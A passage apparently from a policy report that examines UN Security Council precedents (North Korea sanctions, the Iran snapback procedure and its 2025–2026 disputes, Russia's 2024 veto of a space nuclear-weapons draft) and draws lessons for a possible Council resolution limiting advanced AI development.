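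The United States has also tried diplomacy. President Donald Trump suggested that he might meet Kim during a trip to Asia in November 2026, but Kim did not take up the offer, according to Euronews' *North Korea's leader highlights 'sovereignty' after rebuffing Trump offer for talks* (2026). In 2018 and 2019, when the sanctions were hurting most, Kim met Trump three times and offered to close part of Yongbyon in exchange for relief. He needs a deal less now that Russia is a customer and ally.

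### How often UN sanctions work

North Korea is an extreme case, so it helps to compare it with other UN sanctions. The best-known study of these is by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners led by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho. They examined the sanctions the UN had imposed on particular countries since 1991. Because the Council often changes its demands and measures during a case, they divided each case into episodes, more than sixty in all.

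The consortium distinguished three purposes of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by making a forbidden activity harder or more expensive, and to signal that it has broken an international norm. For each episode, the researchers scored how far each purpose was achieved and how much the UN sanctions had contributed. Sanctions counted as effective only if they did well on both scores. By that standard, they succeeded in coercing about 10 per cent of the time, in constraining about 28 per cent and in signalling about 27 per cent.

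These percentages rest on expert judgment, and they may understate what sanctions can do. The Council tends to impose sanctions on governments that have already resisted milder pressure, and the data leave out threats that work before the Council votes. The consortium also finished collecting its data before 2016, so its figures do not cover the measures that cut North Korea's exports by 90 per cent. Those measures were much broader than the targeted sanctions it studied, but they still did not make North Korea disarm.

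Defenders answer that the sanctions slowed the programme. The UN panel wrote in 2013 that sanctions had very probably delayed North Korea's timetable considerably and had cut off money for its weapons. The claim is reasonable, because a country that must buy parts through smugglers pays more and waits longer. But it is almost impossible to test, since nobody knows how fast the programme would have moved without them.

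There is also some evidence against the sanctions' effectiveness. John Park and Jim Walsh studied North Korea's buyers in China for *Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016) and found that sanctions had in some ways improved the buyers' methods. As the risks rose, North Korea paid higher commissions, which attracted more capable Chinese middlemen. The programme also made its fastest visible progress between 2013 and 2017, after the panel had reported a delay.

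An AI holdout might be easier to constrain. North Korea mines its own uranium, while very few countries can make advanced AI chips, and a large data centre needs thousands of them. A delay could also be valuable if the members of an agreement used it to learn how to control more capable systems. But the Council would have to act much faster than it did with North Korea, where it took more than nine years after the first nuclear test to place any limit on the country's coal.

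## Iran: sanctions built to return despite a veto

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and, unlike North Korea, has never announced that it was leaving. The Security Council was therefore enforcing a treaty against a member rather than binding an outsider, but it also demanded more than the treaty required. In 2006 it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, although the NPT allows enrichment, and by 2010 it had imposed four rounds of sanctions. The Council lifted the sanctions under a 2015 deal, on terms that let a single country in the deal bring them back without the Council voting in favour. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, called snapback, in 2025. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned, and in 2026 they ended the UN's mandate to monitor the sanctions.

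### More than Iran had signed

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and bombs typically need about 90 per cent. The NPT forbids Iran to make nuclear weapons and requires it to accept IAEA safeguards, but sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes. Under Article IV, the treaty's members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council acknowledged that right in Resolution 1887, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, but noted that a member can be assured of the treaty's benefits only if it complies.

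Iran had not complied. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA found that it had concealed nuclear work for about eighteen years. Iran suspended enrichment under a 2003 agreement with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in early 2006. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which Iran had signed but never ratified. On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted in favour.

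The IAEA's board had treated the suspension as a voluntary step to build confidence. In Resolution 1696 of July 2006, the Council invoked Chapter VII "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". In Resolution 1737 that December, it decided that Iran "shall" suspend enrichment and stop work on heavy-water projects, which can help produce plutonium. In Resolution 1929 of 2010, it barred Iran from any activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, although the NPT does not restrict missiles.

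Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, told the Council in July 2006 that a peaceful nuclear programme was no threat to peace, so the Council had no legal basis for acting. The wording of the Iran resolutions lends his argument some support. In them, the Council expressed concern about proliferation risks but never expressly determined that there was a threat to the peace, a finding that Article 39 of the UN Charter requires. Russia and China did not want language that another government could later use to justify an attack. The resolutions therefore cite Article 40 or Article 41 specifically, and lawyers usually infer the missing finding from those references.

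If that inference is right, Iran's treaty right gives it little protection against a Council order. In the Lockerbie case, the International Court of Justice provisionally reasoned that such orders prevail over treaty rights, and that reasoning would also apply to Article IV of the NPT. A state that joined an AI agreement and broke it could likewise face stricter limits than it had agreed to.

### What the votes cost

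The sponsors won Russian and Chinese support mainly by leaving things out.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Main additions | Left out or softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | Demand to suspend enrichment by 31 August | No sanctions |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on nuclear and missile supplies; asset freezes; sanctions committee | Light-water reactors exempt; no travel ban |
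| 1747, March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes | Only "restraint" in selling heavy weapons to Iran |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | Travel ban on some officials; call for cargo inspections | Only vigilance over Iranian banks |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; missile ban; panel of experts | No oil or gas sanctions; most surface-to-air missiles exempt |

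The exemption for light-water reactors protected a power station that Russia was building at Bushehr. In 2010 the arms ban left out surface-to-air missiles such as the S-300, which Russia had contracted to sell to Iran, though Russia cancelled that sale a few months later. On 21 May 2010, three days after presenting the draft resolution, the United States lifted its own sanctions on Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, and the timing suggests that it did so in exchange for Russia's support.

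China bought large amounts of Iranian oil, and the Council never banned that trade. In Resolution 1929 it only noted, in the preamble, a possible connection between Iran's energy income and its nuclear work. The Council found arms easier to restrict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the arms restrictions were not directly connected to the nuclear programme but were part of a US-led effort to pressure Iran.

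Only elected members voted against the Iran resolutions, and their votes did not prevent adoption because the five permanent members agreed. Qatar opposed the first resolution in 2006. Brazil and Turkey opposed the last because they had just persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel, and they thought sanctions would wreck the deal.

Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, although the Congressional Research Service credits UN and other sanctions with slowing the programme. Iran began to negotiate seriously after US and EU sanctions cut deeply into its oil income in 2012. Those sanctions went far beyond what the Council had ordered, but Resolution 1929 had given European governments a basis for acting.

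### A vote in reverse

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and admit inspectors to more places than its safeguards agreement required. The other parties agreed to lift sanctions. The Council thus dropped its order to stop enrichment and accepted limits instead.

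The Western governments feared that Iran would take the relief and then cheat. Bringing the sanctions back would normally need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators solved this in Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. It works as follows:

1. A country taking part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments.
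2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council must vote on such a draft within thirty days of the notice.
4. If it adopts the draft, the sanctions stay lifted. If it does not, the old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, in the same way as before.

Who benefits from the veto depends on what the Council votes on. Suppose Britain wants the sanctions back and Russia does not. Under the ordinary procedure, Britain would propose sanctions and Russia would veto them. Under snapback, the draft resolution keeps the sanctions lifted, so Britain can restore them by vetoing it. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, explained that any permanent member can do this. Russia's own veto cannot help it, because it needs the draft to pass,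 which takes nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

This did not require changing the Charter. The permanent members used their ordinary powers in 2015 to lift the sanctions conditionally, and the later return is a delayed effect of that decision. The American lawyer David Caron had suggested in 1993 that the Council could give a resolution special voting rules for ending it. He was concerned about the opposite problem, that a single permanent member could keep sanctions in force indefinitely by vetoing their repeal.

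Russia and China obtained limits in return. The right to start snapback would end on 18 October 2025, when the Council would also drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Restrictions on conventional arms would end after five years and those on missile supplies after eight. If sanctions returned, they would not apply retroactively to contracts companies signed in the meantime. The two governments also had reason to expect Iran would comply, as it did for the first few years.

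### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. From July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran was exceeding the deal's nuclear limits. On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend the arms embargo, which was due to expire that October. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the draft, while Russia and China voted against it and eleven members abstained. Six days later the United States announced that it was starting snapback.

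The dispute was over whether the United States still counted as a participant. The American government had a respectable textual argument, because Resolution 2231 lists the United States among the participants. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it said this listing gave it a "fixed right" that it could not lose by leaving a non-binding deal.

Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected that a government that had publicly ended its participation could not use a right reserved for participants. Russia also quoted the Namibia opinion, in which the International Court of Justice had said that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. Their reading seems more natural, since snapback was meant to protect participants from a breach by Iran, not to let a country that had already broken the deal end it.

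The Council's presidents that August and September, Indonesia and Niger, put no draft to a vote. When the thirty days ran out, the United States declared that the sanctions were back. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that there was too much uncertainty for him to act, so the UN did not restore its committee or its list of sanctioned people and companies. Other governments carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Snapback was therefore automatic only if enough governments and the UN's staff accepted that a state entitled to start it had done so.

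### The European notice in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. The IAEA estimated that by 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Inspectors had been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. The three governments offered to extend the October deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about the stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and they notified the Council on 28 August.

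South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required draft on 8 September, after no other member had done so. Security Council Report (2025) noted that South Korea waited to schedule the vote while talks continued. The talks led Iran and the IAEA to agree in Cairo on 9 September on steps to resume inspections, but the Europeans judged this insufficient.

On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short, so no member needed to veto it. Britain's delegate said that adopting it would have "permanently terminated" six Council resolutions on Iran.

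A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal for six months, until 18 April 2026. They lost by the same margin, four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). The draft would have offered something to both sides by delaying both the return of sanctions and the October expiry date, after which the Western governments could no longer use snapback.

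The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, as Reuters had reported they would in *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). That was midnight GMT, so some governments date the return to 28 September. Iran again had to stop all enrichment rather than just stay within the 2015 limits. The restored sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them will take an ordinary resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

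Carrying out the threat also had a downside. Iran had warned that it would abandon the Cairo agreement if the sanctions returned, and it declared the agreement dead in November after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution. Some officials said Iran might leave the NPT, but it was still a member in September 2026. Withdrawal would end Iran's duties under the treaty and its safeguards agreement but not under the restored orders, just as North Korea's withdrawal did not free it from Resolution 1718.

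### Is the return valid?

Before the final deadline, Russia's delegate Dmitry Polyansky denied that snapback had taken place and called any attempt to revive the old resolutions "null and void", according to RFE/RL (2025). China, Iran and Russia argue in a joint letter of 18 October 2025, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that Britain, France and Germany had "ceased to perform" their own commitments and so had no standing to complain. They add that the European governments had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure, which provides for talks among officials and then ministers before anyone goes to the Council. On this view, the snapback notice had no effect, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October, and the Council has finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

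The complaint about European conduct has some substance. After the United States left the deal, European companies largely stopped trading with Iran for fear of American penalties, and their governments failed to provide a workable way to continue. In October 2023 the three governments also kept missile and nuclear sanctions that they had promised to lift, saying they were responding to Iran's breaches, which had begun in 2019. Iran said its breaches were a response to European breaches and to the American withdrawal.

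However, Resolution 2231 does not require the country giving notice to have kept its own commitments. Britain's delegate pointed out in September 2025 that a participant only has to notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. If a counter-accusation could stop the process, an accused government would make one. The three governments had also invoked the dispute procedure in January 2020. Iran and its supporters dispute whether they did so properly, but the resolution only encourages participants to use that procedure, so failing to complete it would not obviously invalidate a notice.

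China's delegate also argued in June 2026 that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on the use of snapback. This is the weakest objection, because the permanent members designed the procedure to work without consensus. Requiring consensus would have given Russia and China back the power they gave up in 2015 to block the return of sanctions.

The argument about expiry depends on the others. Under Resolution 2231, the October 2025 terminations do not take place if snapback has already restored the old resolutions. So if the notice of 28 August was valid, most of Resolution 2231 did not expire and the sanctions have no end date, but if it was void, the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October. States have no reliable way to get a binding ruling on whether the notice was valid.

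The European case is stronger on the text, and the conduct of the Council and UN officials supports it. In 2020 the Council's presidents refused to hold a vote and the secretary-general refused to act. But in 2025 the president submitted a draft, the Council voted on it, and UN staff then restored the committee's website and the sanctions list. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records the staff's position that the measures applied again from 27 September. Russia's delegate called that position "erroneous and unlawful".

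### The committee and the panel in 2026

Snapback revived the 1737 Committee, which oversees the sanctions, and its panel of experts. Neither has functioned properly. In March 2026 Russia and China said jointly that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" either body, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

Like the North Korea committee, the Iran committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China could block it without using a veto. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they did so. In March, the United States, as Council president, filled in for the committee's missing chair and drafted its report, but Russia and China objected to the draft. In April they apparently rejected candidates for the panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. The list's entries mostly date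 from 2010 or earlier, so it may omit companies that have since taken over the same trade.

The dispute over the return of sanctions on Iran has also disrupted other committees. The Council normally agrees on all its committee chairs together, and the dispute prevented an agreement for 2026. The committees for North Korea and Resolution 1540 therefore also had no chair that year, which made it harder to oversee measures that Russia and China still accepted as binding.

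Supporters of the sanctions did better in procedural votes, which no member can veto. Russia tried to prevent Council meetings on the committee's work on 12 March and 9 June, but lost both times by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions until the committee could work again. Other members also spoke of an oversight gap, but the Council did not adopt Liberia's proposal at that meeting.

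Snapback had restored the panel's mandate for only one year, as Resolution 1929 had first provided, so extending it past September required an ordinary resolution. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the American draft to extend it. Russia's delegation argued that there was no longer a legal basis even for the meeting, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The veto changed little in practice. The Council had already gone a year without a panel because members could not agree on its experts, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026).

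The results have depended closely on the voting rule for each step:

| Step | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | A notice, then a failed draft | Returned in September 2025 |
| Hold Council meetings on them | Nine votes, no veto | Held |
| Appoint experts and update the list | Consensus of all fifteen members | Blocked |
| Extend the panel | Nine votes and no veto cast | Vetoed |

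The negotiators of 2015 protected the sanctions from a later veto, but not the monitoring. They could have made the monitoring panel last as long as the sanctions. Appointing experts by consensus would still have been a problem, but the negotiators could have let the secretary-general choose them. Any AI resolution that borrowed snapback would need to settle these details at the start, while the permanent members still agreed.

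On 9 September the IAEA's board again reported Iran to the Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. Iran had refused inspectors access to the bombed sites and called safe access "materially impossible". The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, voted against this one, as did Niger. The 2006 referral led to a binding order within six months. The Arms Control Association thought action unlikely this time. The Council would have had little new to order anyway, since Resolution 1737 already requires Iran to stop enriching and cooperate with inspectors.

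### Who carries out the restored sanctions

Many governments have acted on the return of the UN sanctions. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days. Turkey froze the assets of listed Iranian people and companies on 1 October 2025. This is better evidence of the procedure's legal force than anything the United States did, because Turkey trades heavily with Iran and had voted against the sanctions in Resolution 1929. In June 2026 eight Western and Arab governments, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all UN members to apply the measures fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

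Russia and China do not accept that there are any restored sanctions to apply. In a statement carried by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the United States accuses Russia of directly violating them. It says that Russia supplied attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, in violation of Resolution 1929, and has repeatedly acquired short-range missiles from Iran, in violation of Resolution 1747. Resolution 1929 expressly forbids states to sell attack helicopters to Iran. But the United States is at war with Iran, and there is no UN panel to check its claims. Without a panel, it is also hard to say how much trade the restored sanctions have stopped.

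China matters more to Iran's economy because it has been by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. That trade breaks American sanctions but not the Council's. Unlike the 2017 measures against North Korea, the restored resolutions would leave Iran with its main source of foreign income even if China fully complied with them.

Western governments are looking for a substitute for the panel. France said after the September veto that it would study how to ensure enforcement. Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported that by 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. The obvious model is the eleven-country team that replaced the North Korea panel, but Russia and China would be even less likely to accept such a team's findings on Iran than its findings on North Korea, because they deny that the Iran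 sanctions exist.

Britain told the General Assembly at about the same time that the measures remained "fully in force" and "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). That is probably correct under the text of Resolution 2231. Russia and China gave up their power to veto the return of sanctions on Iran in 2015, but they can still choose not to enforce the sanctions on their own ports, banks and arms exporters.

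## Weapons in space, 2024: a draft vetoed by the state it concerned

Unlike India, Pakistan, Syria, North Korea and Iran, Russia has a veto in the Council. In April 2024 it vetoed a resolution drafted by the United States and Japan that mostly repeated a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which Russia had accepted in 1967. According to the United States, Russia was developing such a weapon. The draft gave no orders and named no country, and thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it.

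### The alleged weapon and the 1967 treaty

On 15 February 2024 the White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. Kimball (2024), in *U.S. Warns of New Russian ASAT Program*, reports that Kirby said Russia had not deployed the system, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. American officials later described it as a satellite carrying a nuclear device. Detonating the device would most likely disable other satellites with an electromagnetic pulse, according to Samson and Walton (2024) in *FAQ*, a Secure World Foundation briefing.

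Russia denied the claim. Its spokesman Dmitry Peskov called it a ruse to make Congress approve aid for Ukraine, according to PBS's *Russia has obtained troubling capability for anti-satellite space weapon, White House says*. President Vladimir Putin said on 20 February that Russia was "categorically against" placing nuclear weapons in space. Kimball called this a "nondenial denial", and Putin did not mention developing such weapons.

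Russia said the satellite was for scientific research. Mallory Stewart, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, disputed this in a May interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, transcribed in *The Nuclear Option* (2024). She said that no other spacecraft used the satellite's orbit, and that the orbit had more radiation than most low orbits but too little for the accelerated testing of electronics that Russia had given as the purpose. The United States kept most of its intelligence secret, so other governments could do little to check the accusation.

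Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids its members to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It does not forbid developing them on the ground. By April 2024 the treaty had 115 members, including all five permanent members of the Council. No organisation implements the treaty as the IAEA implements nuclear safeguards, and Stewart gave this as the reason for going to the Council.

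### A draft that added one request

The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2024) of 24 April, proposed by the United States and Japan, would have affirmed that the treaty's members must comply with it, including the ban in Article IV. Only paragraph 6 went beyond existing law, by calling on all UN members, including those outside the treaty, not to develop nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction specifically designed for space. Stewart described this as a step beyond the treaty, but still "a request".

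The draft did not mention Chapter VII or determine that there was a threat to the peace. It used "Decides" only to keep the matter on the Council's agenda, and it provided for no inspections, monitoring body or penalties. It appealed to states outside the treaty to join "without delay and without conditions", the phrase the Council had used in 1998 when it urged India and Pakistan to join the NPT. Adopting the draft would hardly have changed Russia's legal obligations.

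The sponsors still had to negotiate for five weeks. Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) describes two rounds of in-person talks and three revised drafts after the first draft of 14 March. On 9 April the sponsors put a fourth version under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. China and Russia objected on 11 April because they wanted the text to cover weapons of every kind. The sponsors offered a paragraph on the need for further measures against an arms race in space, including legally binding ones, but this did not satisfy either country.

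### The votes in April and May

This disagreement was much older than the alleged Russian weapon. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space. Western governments preferred norms of responsible behaviour, which could include both binding and non-binding rules. In October 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed both approaches, adopting a Russian resolution by 122 votes to 49 and a British one by 166 to 9.

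Russia and China took a paragraph from the Russian resolution and proposed it as an amendment to the American and Japanese draft. The amendment called on all states to prevent "for all time" the placement of weapons in space. It also called on them to prevent the threat or use of force in space, from space against Earth, and from Earth against objects in space.

The Council voted on the amendment first, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024). Seven members voted for it and seven against, with Switzerland abstaining, as the same fifteen countries had split in the First Committee. All ten elected members then voted for the draft itself, including the five that had voted for the amendment. Only Russia voted against the draft, and China abstained.

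Russia responded with its own draft, co-sponsored by Belarus, China, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria, which the Council rejected on 20 May. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2024) of that date, the Russian text, repeated word for word the request not to develop nuclear weapons for space. It added the paragraph from the failed amendment and a call to conclude a binding agreement as soon as possible.

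| Text | Nuclear weapons in space | Other weapons in space | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Japanese draft, 24 April | Affirms the treaty ban; asks states not to develop them | Emphasises the need for further measures | 13, 1, 1 (vetoed) |
| Russian-Chinese amendment, 24 April | Leaves the draft's wording as it was | Asks states to prevent their placement | 7, 7, 1 |
| Russian draft, 20 May | Same as the US-Japanese draft | Same as the amendment, with a call to conclude a treaty | 7, 7, 1 |

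The Russian draft received seven votes, two short of the nine required for adoption, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes to block it. Ecuador voted for it but asked why the Council should go through "a useless process whose outcome was already known".

### Russia's objection to lawmaking in the Council

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said in April that the ban on weapons of mass destruction in space had been in force for 57 years and needed no reaffirming. He accused the sponsors of singling out those weapons to hide their unwillingness to give up other weapons. He also said the draft's only purpose was to vilify Russia.

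His other objection was that the sponsors were using the Council "to introduce new restrictions" found neither in the treaty nor anywhere else. He said decisions on space security should involve all UN members. He repeated the point on 6 May, when the General Assembly held the debate that now follows every veto. According to UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of space arms race resolution* (2024), he called it "inadmissible" to impose such obligations without holding expert, legal and technical discussions first.

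Critics had made similar complaints about Resolution 1540, which Russia sponsored, but that resolution imposed obligations, whereas the 2024 draft only called on states not to develop a type of weapon. Nebenzia's two arguments also seem to conflict, since he said both that the draft repeated existing law and that it made new law. They are compatible only because the treaty covers placing the weapons and the draft added developing them.

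Russia then weakened the objection further by putting the same request in its own draft. At the UN Security Council's *9630th meeting* (2024), Japan's delegate quoted Nebenzia's words about involving all UN members and said he could find no consistency in Russia's approach. France's delegate noted that 15 paragraphs of the Russian draft came directly from the text Russia had vetoed. Nebenzia replied that the United States and Japan had brought the subject to the Council first. That explains why Russia answered them there, but it means that Russia objected more to the draft's limited scope, or to its sponsors' motives, than to lawmaking in the Council.

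China abstained. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, agreed with the parts of the draft on the Outer Space Treaty but called the whole incomplete and unbalanced. He preferred to discuss space security in specialised bodies where all states could take part equally, and warned that hurrying a divided Council would damage its authority. The New York Times' *U.S. seeks to build world pressure on Russia over space nuclear weapon* (2024) reports that Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, had earlier asked Chinese officials to use their influence with Putin. China's abstention is little evidence of whether it would have blocked the draft alone, because Russia's veto was enough to defeat it.

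### Why the Western members rejected a wider ban

In May the American delegate, Robert Wood, said that the Russian draft contained "a lengthy binding mechanism that cannot be verified". This was a poor description of the text, which only called for further measures and for talks on "reliably verifiable" agreements. Wood's criticism better fits the treaty that Russia and China proposed in 2008.

The United States had set out its case against that treaty in a diplomatic note in 2018. It argued that many space systems have both civilian and military uses, so no definition of a space weapon would satisfy everyone without unfairly restricting civilian activity. A satellite that can approach and repair others, for example, could also disable them. The United States also argued that no space arms control treaty could be verified, because inspecting objects in orbit is not feasible. South Korea and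 France also raised the problems of definition and verification in May.

In April, Japan's ambassador, Kazuyuki Yamazaki, also complained that the proposed treaty would not cover threats such as the ground-launched missile Russia had used to destroy a satellite in 2021. He argued that the treaty was inconsistent with the UN Charter because the Charter allows states to use force in self-defence. Britain's main objection was that further measures should be debated outside the Council. Russia had made a similar objection to the American and Japanese draft.

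The difficulty of defining a space weapon is a stronger argument for a narrow ban than the difficulty of verification. The United States and Japan had proposed no way to verify their own draft either, and secret development on the ground would be harder to detect than a launch. But governments know what a nuclear weapon is, so they would know what a narrow ban prohibits, whereas they could keep arguing over which satellites count as weapons.

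### Whether the sponsors expected it to pass

Russia was always likely to veto the draft. Jessica West of the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares said that nobody would expect Russia to vote for a resolution aimed at its own conduct, according to Breaking Defense's *Russia vetos US-Japan resolution against nukes in space* (2024). In March, Bloomberg News' *US and Japan Team Up to Warn Against Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2024) had described the first draft as part of an American effort to increase pressure on Russia.

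The sponsors could gain from either result. A Russian vote in favour would have made a later deployment more embarrassing, and a veto could serve as evidence against Russia. The White House used the veto that way the same day, when Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Russia’s Veto*, argued that Russia would not have vetoed the draft if it really did not intend to deploy nuclear weapons in space.

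That inference is weak, because a government may also reject a text it sees as an accusation, whether or not the accusation is true. Russia also proposed the same request in May, which counts against the inference, but only slightly, since Russia could expect that draft to fail.

The sponsors made some effort to win Russia over. Stewart said they had met Russia and China many times, doubled the number of paragraphs in the preamble and tried to keep the text free of politics. But they called the vote without an agreement with Russia on the satellite. Switzerland's delegate said in May that the two drafts had enough in common for consensus and blamed the failure on a lack of flexibility and trust.

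### How far the case carries over to AI

In April, South Korea's delegate listed artificial intelligence among the emerging technologies complicating international security, and said the draft could have been a meaningful step towards addressing such trends in the Council.

A binding limit on AI would be harder to pass in one respect. Russia vetoed a draft that reaffirmed a duty it already had and included no means of enforcement. The United States and China have no comparable treaty on AI to reaffirm, so both would have to accept a new obligation. Wang, who cites both space drafts, argues that political changes have made it impossible for the Council to expand its lawmaking. The drafts support this only indirectly, because neither would have created a binding duty. Still, if the permanent members cannot agree on a nonbinding text, they are unlikely to agree on a binding one about the same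 subject.

But in 2024 the powers concerned had not first reached an agreement with each other, as the United States and Russia had over Syria in 2013. If the United States and China reached a similar agreement on AI and then brought it to the Council, neither would have to accept a public accusation against itself. If one of them instead used secret intelligence to propose a resolution against the other's most advanced laboratory, it should expect the other to veto it, as Russia did.

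A government that disliked a narrow limit on the most capable AI systems could also copy the Russian and Chinese amendment. It could propose adding all military uses of AI, or a ban on restricting chip exports, and then present the other side's refusal as proof of bad faith. Five elected members voted for both the narrow draft and the wider amendment in 2024, so such a proposal could attract real support. The sponsors of an AI resolution would need to agree on its scope with the other permanent members before publishing a text.

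Verification might be easier for AI than for satellites. A large data centre stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity, and inspectors could enter it if the host government let them. The forbidden activity would be harder to define than a nuclear weapon, because AI has many civilian uses. A limit on the computing power used in training would at least give inspectors something to measure, whereas the Russian and Chinese amendment never defined a weapon.

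A failed vote on AI could also leave a larger gap than the failed vote on space weapons did. The Outer Space Treaty still bound Russia after its veto, as the American and Swiss delegates pointed out in April. If a permanent member vetoed a resolution on AI without having joined an AI agreement, no earlier promise would bind it.

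## What the permanent members have said about AI in the Council

The five permanent members are very unequal in AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese and three from French. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but the order at the top has not changed. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) still described the United States and China as the two dominant players in September 2026.

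Britain and France are well behind the United States and China in AI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and France's best-known developer, Mistral, is much smaller than its American rivals. Russia is further behind. Its main models come from the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, and Western export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips. A limit on the most capable systems would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, so Britain and France have much less to lose by calling for one.

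### Meetings without an agreed text

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. He thought specialists should first debate it elsewhere, perhaps for several years. Nine months later, Russia made much the same objection to the American and Japanese draft resolution on space weapons.

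The United States called the second meeting, on 19 December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) reports that speakers agreed AI could help with peacekeeping and conflict prevention but could also enable cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and that many stressed international cooperation. In March 2024 the United States had also sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The resolution encouraged safe and trustworthy AI, but it was not binding and covered only civilian uses.

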